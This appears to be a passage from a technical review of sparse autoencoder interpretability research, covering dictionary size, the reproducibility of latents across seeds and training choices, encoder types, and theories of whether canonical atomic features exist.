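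Width probably mattered so little for two reasons. A classifier that uses 16 or 128 latents can recombine a concept that a larger dictionary has split. The tasks also come mostly from public datasets, and many involve common concepts that even a small dictionary should cover, so they cannot show much about the rare concepts that larger dictionaries add.

Ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations did better than SAE classifiers. When the researchers used validation data to choose between the two, they selected the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average advantage when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

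In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, one latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who tested the latent only on English would probably think "living rooms" was a good label for it.

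A shortage of latents does not fully explain why direct classifiers outperform SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained direct classifiers for the 4,096 most common features in their artificial data and got an average F1 of 0.974. The best SAEs with 4,096 latents, enough for one for each of those features, reached about 0.88.

Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) write in *Shaped SAEs* that newer designs, including their own, have addressed these objections. Their SAEs, with about 16,000 and 32,000 latents, outperformed both earlier SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench when only a few units could be used. But they describe their gains on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks as marginal, so the objections have not been fully answered.

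### Width and sparsity together

The effect of width can depend on how many latents are active. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained TopK SAEs on document embeddings (one vector per document) and used the latents to describe the topics in a collection. They tested this method, MonoTM, on newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and scientific abstracts. They accepted a latent's label if a second language model could use it to predict which documents activated the latent.

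When few latents could be active on each document, larger dictionaries often had fewer latents that fired enough to pass the researchers' threshold. This happened for the newsgroup posts and news stories, but for the scientific abstracts, more latents passed as the dictionary grew. Larger dictionaries helped more often when more latents could be active.

The sizes of the collections may explain much of the difference. With 4 latents active per document and 20,480 in the dictionary, the average latent fires on one document in 5,120, or about nine of the 46,985 scientific abstracts and about four of the roughly 20,000 newsgroup posts. Both averages are below the 20 activating documents per latent that Joh and Yu's labelling procedure calls for. With 32 active latents per document, they rise to about 73 and 31.

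The best setting also depended on the purpose. For the newsgroup posts, with 2,048 latents, raising the number of active latents from 8 to 32 cut the number with reliable labels from 721 to 282. But the topics that Joh and Yu inferred from the latents matched the known categories better, with F1 rising from 0.56 to 0.66. Very wide dictionaries with very few active latents were among the worst for inferring topics, and the best results came from increasing dictionary width and the number of active latents together.

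### When a missing latent is evidence of absence

Unless a search would probably find a latent for a concept the model represents, failing to find one is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that Claude represents a particular London borough, and the search finds latents for 60% of the boroughs Claude represents and never produces a false match. Failing to find a latent for that borough lowers the analyst's confidence only to 78%. If the search found latents for 95% of the boroughs Claude represents, confidence would fall to 31%.

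An analyst can estimate this success rate by running the same search on similar concepts that the model can explain correctly. For the Grünfeld Defence, these would be other chess openings that appear about as often in the SAE's training text. Failing to find a latent for the Grünfeld Defence is informative if the search finds latents for 19 out of 20 of these openings, but it provides almost no evidence if the search finds them for only 5. The search should start from the latents that fire on many different passages about the opening, because a search through labels would miss a latent with a bad label.

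A thorough search that finds no latent dedicated to a concept shows only that the dictionary lacks one. Claiming that the model itself lacks the concept also requires a linear probe that fails to detect it, just as it does when a latent is inactive.

The largest available dictionary makes sense for finding a rare, specific concept. For a broad concept such as "dog", a larger dictionary can be worse because of splitting and absorption. An analyst who cannot find a broad concept in a large dictionary should also search a smaller one before concluding that it is absent.

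## Dictionaries of the same size that disagree

At a fixed dictionary size, the random seed, the training data, the type of encoder and the loss can all change which latents an SAE learns. This is the SAE version of the zoning effect in geography.

### Matching latents

Latent 500 in one dictionary has no particular connection to latent 500 in another, because reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes. Researchers therefore have to pair up the latents before comparing two dictionaries. They usually measure similarity by the cosine between decoder directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

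The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with B1 and 0.30 with B2, while A2 has 0.90 with B1 and 0.20 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that gives a total of 1.20 instead of 1.15. A1 then appears to have no close match, although its similarity to B1 is 0.95.

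Such cases seem to be rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods on SAEs for GPT-2 and got nearly the same set of matched latents.

The threshold matters more. Most studies count a latent as shared if its match has a cosine of at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, even the best rescaling of one direction leaves out about half of the other's squared length. But 0.7 is far above chance, since among 32,768 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given latent typically has a cosine of about 0.15. A match at 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two latents are related but weak evidence that they are the same. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of reproducible latents fell for every type of SAE they compared.

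Some studies avoid a threshold by reporting the average cosine of matched pairs, but the average doesn't show how similarity varies across pairs. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that 60% of pairs are identical and 40% have a cosine of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, all the latents would count as shared in the first case and 60% in the second.

### How much the seed changes

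Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia 160M. Training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

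Training more dictionaries recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. One, whose label scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. An analyst with only the second dictionary might never have known that such a latent could exist.

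Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic and that researchers should treat consistency across seeds as a standard test of an SAE. Their TopK SAEs, also trained on Pythia 160M, reached an average matched cosine of 0.80. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site in the model | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream at layer 8 |
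| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Measure | Share of latents above 0.7 | Average cosine |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

Song and colleagues also tried a range of training settings and kept those that gave the highest consistency, so an analyst should not expect the same consistency from an SAE tuned for something else. Their smaller dictionary probably helped too, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller dictionaries. Their shorter training, however, should have lowered consistency.

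The two results are closer than they look. In one breakdown by Song and colleagues, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. About one latent in six therefore had no good counterpart, even with settings chosen for consistency. Given the average cosine of 0.80, the share of pairs above 0.7 was between 46% and 83%.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had more latents that almost never fired. Such latents may stay close to their random starting directions, which would lower the average consistency. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

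Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore agree more than two trained from different seeds would, which can mislead people who compare them.

### Which latents fail to reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest of these seed studies. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. I'll call the first group stable latents and the second unstable latents.

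Unstable latents mostly respond to how words are spelled. Among latents with good labels, 39% of the unstable ones had the word "substring" in their label, compared with 11% of the stable ones. Typical unstable latents fire on words beginning with "Tro" or containing "wr", while typical stable ones fire on "no longer" and similar negations, or on reflexive pronouns.

Unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. Reconstruction and next-token prediction still suffered much less than when they removed stable latents. Instability is therefore less of a concern for someone studying what drives the model's output on ordinary text than for someone looking for a rare behaviour, which would barely affect these averages. Song and colleagues likewise found that rare latents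 matched worst, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

As Gerasimov and colleagues lengthened training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights could still have high label scores, but few of their latents reappeared across seeds. Unlike label scores, reappearance therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one.

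Reappearing across seeds doesn't show that a latent is correct, however. Absorption and mixing lower the loss whatever the seed, so training favors the same mistakes in every run. For example, a "starts with S" latent could reappear in all 96 dictionaries and fail to activate on "short" in every one. In these experiments, TopK SAEs became more stable as fewer latents were active, but an L0 that is too low causes latents to mix features.

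### Training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the dictionary size fixed and varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million, reconstruction and several other scores were generally close to the reference, but the latents were not. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose:

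| Training activations | Encoder and decoder matchings agree | Shared, with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The test in the middle column is much weaker than it seems. In a similar comparison of ReLU SAEs, one pair of latents passed it with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, even though one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

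These SAEs may also have started from the same seed, because two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. If so, runs with different seeds might share even fewer latents at these budgets.

The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. At 5 million activations, the vectors in the varied sample were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream. SAEs trained on the varied samples got better label scores in 79% of comparisons but reconstructed activations less well. Analysts who judge dictionaries by their labels could therefore prefer different training samples from those who judge by reconstruction, and get different latents as a result.

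### What each encoder can pick out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each type of encoder can isolate only concepts arranged in certain ways. ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on one side of a flat boundary, so they can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. A latent in a TopK SAE fires only if its response is among the k strongest, which lets TopK separate concepts by angle.

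Suppose three concepts lie in a plane, in directions 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and each can have any strength from 1 to 2. A ReLU latent pointing at 30 degrees must have a threshold below 1 to fire on weak examples of the middle concept. But a strong example of the first concept has a projection of 2 × cos 30° ≈ 1.73 onto that direction, so the latent fires on it too. Changing the latent's direction doesn't help, because no straight line separates the middle concept from the other two. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and one latent along each direction identifies the concept correctly every time, because the latent closest in angle always has the largest value.

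TopK has a different weakness. It uses the same number of latents on every input, although some concepts need one dimension and others need several. If k is 1, it can use only one of the two perpendicular latents needed to represent most points in a two-dimensional concept, but raising k to 2 leaves a spare latent whenever a one-dimensional concept appears alone. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of latents they use from input to input. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions.

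The encoder also affects how much the seed matters. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
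| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The most stable type of dictionary reconstructs activations worst, but greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

Barez and colleagues recommend trying several SAE types, because findings that hold across them have stronger support. The argument about boundaries is a reason to choose types that make different assumptions. Agreement between a ReLU and a TopK SAE is more informative than agreement between a ReLU and a JumpReLU SAE, which could miss the same concept for the same reason.

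### Training on the model's output

The standard loss trains an SAE to reconstruct activations, including parts that hardly affect what the model does next. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead put the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2 small and trained the SAE to keep the model's output probabilities the same, with the usual sparsity penalty. They called this end-to-end training and the standard method local training.

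In one comparison, a local SAE and an end-to-end SAE harmed the model's predictions by about the same amount, but the local SAE used 69 latents per token and the end-to-end SAE used 28. The end-to-end latents differed greatly between seeds, while the local ones were similar. The end-to-end SAE also moved the activations in later layers further from their original values, which suggests that the model was computing nearly the same output in a different way.

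A third version added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. It used 37 latents per token, and its latents were similar across seeds. Many resembled local latents, but a distinct group did not. All three SAEs began with 46,080 latents, though they ended with different numbers in use (26,000, 22,000 and 15,000). Even with the same layer and starting size, the latents an SAE learned depended on whether training aimed to preserve the activations, the output or both.

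### Different latents in the same space

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same thing. Suppose a model represents a feature in three dimensions. One dictionary has latents along the axes (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The other has latents along

(2,2,−1)/3, (−1,2,2)/3 and (2,−1,2)/3

which are also perpendicular and of length one. Each dictionary also has latents in the three opposite directions, because activations can't be negative. Both can reconstruct every vector in the space perfectly. But the highest cosine between any latent in one and any latent in the other is 2/3. With a threshold of 0.7 they share nothing, and with a threshold of 0.65 they share everything.

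Suppose the activation is (1,0,0), and an analyst removes the most active latent to see what it does. In the first dictionary, this removes the whole vector. In the second, three latents are active, with activations of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and removing one of the two most active removes only 4/9 of the squared length. The analyst would reach different conclusions about how much a single latent matters. Removing all the latents for this feature would have the same effect in both dictionaries.

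Two dictionaries can have different latents and still support the same finding. A claim that latent 3450 controls a behaviour depends on one dictionary's choice of axes, but a claim that a particular three-dimensional part of the activations controls it does not, provided that both dictionaries cover the same space and the analyst can identify the right group of latents in each.

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that real dictionaries work this way. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents from one seed accounted for the unstable latents from other seeds almost as well as for the originals. In an artificial test, 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 shared a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered that plane much better than chance.

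The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial case because the shared space is so large. The unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, by the researchers' measure of effective dimension. Two unrelated sets of directions confined to a space that size would also overlap a good deal. The researchers say their results don't prove that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

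When an SAE has more latents than the data has features, its latents can also vary between training runs, even when every run finds all the features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77, because each run used its extra latents differently.

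### A stable finding from unstable latents?

A physics-informed neural network is trained to predict the solution to a differential equation at a given position x and time t, with a penalty for breaking the equation. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained three such networks for each of six equations, then trained three SAEs with 512 latents each on the 128-neuron last hidden layer of each network.

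The SAEs hardly agreed. The average matched cosine ranged from 0.331 to 0.371 across the equations, and only 1% to 2% of latents had a match above 0.7. For comparison, matching two sets of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would give an average of about 0.25.

Patil and colleagues nevertheless report that the latents have consistently localised effects on the network's output. They removed one latent's contribution from the hidden layer, measured how much the output changed at each position and time, and calculated the smallest share of the domain that contained 80% of the total change. For the heat equation, this share averaged 17% for SAE latents and 70% for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They argue that this localisation is a property of the network, since it stays stable while the latents do not.

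Their evidence doesn't establish this. The stability they cite is across seeds of the physics network, not seeds of the SAE, and they measured effects using only the first of each network's three SAEs. They also write that the measure varied by less than 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads may include differences between physical quantities as well as between networks.

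The measure also has a more basic problem. The network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so removing latent i changes the output by fᵢ times a constant. The effect is therefore localised exactly when the latent's activity is, and the sparsity penalty pushes latents to be inactive on most inputs whatever the seed. A sparse dictionary with a linear encoder averaged 34%, close to the SAEs' 32% and far below the 59% for principal components, which supports this reading. Localisation may well be stable across SAE seeds, but that stability would reflect the SAEs more than the network.

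The finding that each physical quantity has a latent that tracks it may be more stable. For a given equation, the strongest correlation between a latent and a physical quantity varied little across the three networks, with standard deviations between 0.008 and 0.052, even though each network had its own SAE. In one equation, a wave moves at speed 30 and the solution depends only on x − 30t. The best latent's correlation with x − 30t averaged 0.94, although the networks' solutions were off by about 95%. Patil and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the structure of the equation without solving it.

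Even a finding this stable could come from a latent that only tracks time, t, which is one of the network's two inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, then x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with t, so such a latent would pass the same test. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for GPT-2, would show whether the correlation depends on anything the network learned.

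## Whether a correct set of units exists

Disagreement between dictionaries would matter less if one of them were right and the others approximated it. The right one would consist of canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size yields such a set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that models may well be built from atomic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them.

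### The argument against canonical units

The argument has four premises:

1. A canonical set must be complete and atomic as well as unique.
2. Small dictionaries are incomplete, because larger ones have latents for things they miss.
3. Large dictionaries are not atomic, because many of their latents are combinations.
4. No size in between avoids both problems.

No dictionary size therefore gives canonical units. This conclusion is about SAEs, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Their argument doesn't need to rely on uniqueness, though the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is also evidence against uniqueness.

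### Stitching

To test whether small dictionaries are incomplete, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and the same L1 penalty weight. They then took a latent from a larger dictionary, added its contribution to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction, and measured the change in error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary probably already captured the same information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

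Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sort latents by decoder direction. A latent in the larger dictionary is novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. In the post that introduced the method, Bussmann and Leask report what happened when they added each of 1,536 latents, one at a time, to the dictionary of 768:

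| | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

The threshold predicts the direction of the change for 80% of latents. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma Scope. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error. This is perhaps because the L1 penalty shrinks activations in the small dictionary and a partial copy of an existing latent makes up some of the shortfall.

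One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the small dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent is active, the small dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than usual and the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the small dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, about half the improvement from using the larger dictionary.

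A different seed could also produce latents without a match, so Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Only 57% of the latents in the 1,536 dictionary had one in the 768 dictionary. The gap is much too large for the seed to explain, so this is good evidence that the small dictionary is incomplete, though not that every dictionary is.

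Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, but they can replace the latents they overlap with. Leask and colleagues link latents across two dictionaries when their similarity is above the threshold, then swap each linked group as a whole. Most swaps raise the error, but almost all reduce the number of active latents. Some groups show ordinary splitting, with one latent in the smaller dictionary linked to several in the larger one. In others, one latent in the larger dictionary resembles several in the smaller one, which splitting doesn't explain.

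### Blue squares

Suppose a model has separate directions for three colours and three shapes, and every input describes one coloured shape. Leask and colleagues credit this example to Smith (2024), *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active. If the directions are perpendicular and all strengths are 1, the nine-latent dictionary has the lower L1 penalty, for the same reason that using one latent for a labrador has a lower penalty than using two.

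In composition, a dictionary learns latents for combinations of features, such as "blue square", instead of for each feature separately. This can happen even when the features are independent, as colour and shape can be, whereas "labrador" always implies "dog". With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary would need 100 latents for the combinations but only 20 for the separate features. An analyst who looks for "blue" in the larger dictionary would find ten latents, one for each shape, and each would miss most blue things.

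### Meta-SAEs

If large dictionaries are full of such combinations, it should be possible to build their decoder directions from a smaller set of directions. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to describe each of the 49,152 latents in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

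The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A trained dictionary would do better on random vectors, but probably not ten times better, so the latents do share structure. The unexplained variance, almost half of the total, could still include whatever is specific to Einstein.

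In a test of the labels, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the labels of a latent's meta-latents and was asked to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a hint as vague as "science" would often be enough. The result shows that the meta-latents are on the right topic, but not that the latent is made of them.

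The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary can therefore be roughly described using those of a small one.

But a direction that can be decomposed may still represent a single feature. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germans because the concepts are related. A causal test would help distinguish these cases. If the Einstein latent is only a sum of its parts, adding the parts to the model's activations should have the same effect as adding the latent, and adding only the remainder of the latent should have very little effect.

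If the loss causes composition, a different loss should reduce it. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 large and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its decoder directions. Latents then fired together 7.5% less, by a measure that adjusts for how often each one fires, and the average label score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, only 51.6% of matched latents got a better label score, and the strongest penalty made latents fire together more.

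Levinson's examples look more like splitting than the removal of composition. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", with a label score of 0.727. The new SAE had one latent for "too hot" and another for "me too", with label scores of 0.681 and 0.174. Separating the senses may be useful, but it makes the latents narrower and doesn't recover a general unit.

The weakest premise is that no dictionary size avoids both problems. All eight GPT-2 dictionaries had an L0 (the average number of active latents per token) between 35 and 44, even though the largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest. The composition in the large dictionaries could therefore come from too few active latents rather than too many latents in total.

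### A theory in which the units exist

Peng and colleagues start by assuming that atoms exist. Every activation vector is

x = Az

where A has M columns of length one, the atomic directions, and z lists how strongly each atom is present. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also be different enough for z to be recoverable from x. Formally, there must be a fixed γ above zero such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

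Their uniqueness theorem compares A with any other dictionary that reconstructs every input exactly and meets the same kind of condition. It assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions:

- No dictionary can manage with fewer than K active latents.
- A dictionary with M latents and at most K active must be identical to A, apart from the order.
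- A dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some input.

The nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes is an apparent counterexample that works only because every strength in the example is 1. In that case, it needs one active latent where the six-latent dictionary needs two. When strengths vary, one latent per combination can't reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, if "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, the "blue square" latent misses 10% of the activation's squared length.

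The theorem also excludes some composed dictionaries by definition. The sum of "blue square" and "red circle" is the same vector as the sum of "blue circle" and "red square", so a dictionary with all four latents can describe one activation in two ways. The condition on A rules this out when two or more latents can be active, but SAE training does not.

The theorem also doesn't cover hierarchies, because it requires inputs with every combination of atoms, and no input contains a labrador without a dog. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for parents and children, but it guarantees only that the latents fire on the right inputs. The child's decoder direction can still include a negative amount of the parent's, so the decoder directions in a hierarchy aren't unique even under this theory.

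*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives another uniqueness proof, using its own definition of atoms, and shows that SAEs with threshold activations can identify these atoms under certain conditions. All of these proofs show what follows if a model has atoms, but none establishes that real models have them.

### What larger dictionaries should recover

A real SAE is probably far smaller than M and never exact. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle covers this case, provided that the SAE allows the right number of active latents. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. Then a dictionary of size m with a nearly optimal loss recovers atom i if

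pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries have a smaller T(m), so more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the number of latents only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered. C is also unknown, so no percentage of stable latents in a real dictionary could contradict the theorem. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

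The theory leads to three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different datasets should share latents for whatever the datasets have in common. And a large enough dictionary should have latents for both "dog" and "labrador", even if a medium-sized one has lost "dog".

### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of active latents, k, was 32 in the small dictionaries, 64 in the medium ones, and 128 in the two largest.

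A test of stability across sizes matched the latents in each dictionary one-to-one with those in every larger dictionary. A latent counted as persistent only if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Matching by correlation between activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

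They also trained Gemini dictionaries with a second seed at three sizes, which helps separate the effect of size from that of the seed:

| Latents | Matched in a same-size dictionary with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

At 32,768 latents, changing only the seed leaves nearly as many latents unmatched as moving to the two larger sizes. For the smallest dictionary, changing the size leaves many more latents unmatched than changing the seed, though its latents also had to be matched in eight larger dictionaries.

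A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is too low to show that a latent is atomic. If "blue square" is an equal mix of perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions, its cosine similarity with "blue" is 1/√2, or about 0.707, so the two count as a match. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) uses a stricter threshold of 0.9 and reports that, in the early layers of a transformer model of molecules, over 80% of the latents in a smaller dictionary had a match in a larger one, though the share varied with depth.

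For the prediction about training data, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. When principal components were fitted to the same collections, most pairs shared none, and no pair shared more than 15%. Principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be perpendicular to each other and can change a lot when the data change slightly. Eight of the ten pairs of collections also had datasets in common. Even so, the dictionaries shared far more latents than chance would produce.

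To test parents and children, they used word prefixes, places and biological species. On average, single latents identified the categories at every level best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The words starting with "a" show a parent disappearing and coming back. This is the share of words on which the best "a" latent in the Gemini dictionaries fired:

| Words starting with | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
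|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

In the 2,048-latent dictionary, narrower latents fired on many of the words in place of broader ones. The "ab" latent's direction, for example, was mostly "ab" with some "a" mixed in. In the largest dictionary, an "a" latent fired on nearly all of these words, alongside separate latents for the two-letter prefixes.

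However, k was 32 in the dictionary of 2,048 and 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues used 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. The return of the "a" latent is therefore better evidence that parent latents require enough active latents than that they require a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues also suggest that feature splitting may be caused mainly by setting k too low.

In simulations of the theory's ideal case, with known atoms and the right k, 92% to 99% of latents had matching activations in every larger dictionary, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. For real embeddings, the share was 60% to 66%, which could mean that k was wrong, that training was imperfect, or that embeddings are only roughly sums of atoms.

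### Which dictionary is made of the other?

Leask and colleagues describe latents in a large dictionary as combinations of units from a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse with a latent that fires on "transform" and related text. They took it from their Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents and rebuilt its direction from latents in the dictionary of 131,072. The largest components were latents for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, change in general and electrical transformers. They needed 17 latents for a close fit.

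Both decompositions can be accurate, because each pair of vectors can be written as linear combinations of the other. If p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2, then u = (p + q)/√2 and v = (p − q)/√2. Whichever pair an analyst starts with, the other will look composite, so we need a further reason to call one pair atomic. One criterion, from the uniqueness theorem, is to prefer the dictionary that describes every input exactly with the fewest active latents. But no SAE for a large model is exact, so in practice the choice also depends on how much error the analyst accepts.

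### Why the theories disagree about parents and children

Peng and colleagues predict that a large dictionary will have latents for both "dog" and "labrador". Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty the two can't coexist and that splitting continues as the dictionary grows. These conclusions differ because the two theories use different penalties for an active latent.

Take a model with perpendicular directions for "dog", "labrador" and "poodle", and let the strengths of "dog" and of the breed vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Ignoring shrinkage and the decoder offset, three dictionaries compare as follows:

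| Latents | Active at once | Average squared error | Average L1 penalty, before weighting by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each breed | 1 | 0.083 | 0.71 |
| "Dog", "labrador" and "poodle" | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Many for each breed, at different angles | 1 | Close to 0 | 0.77 |

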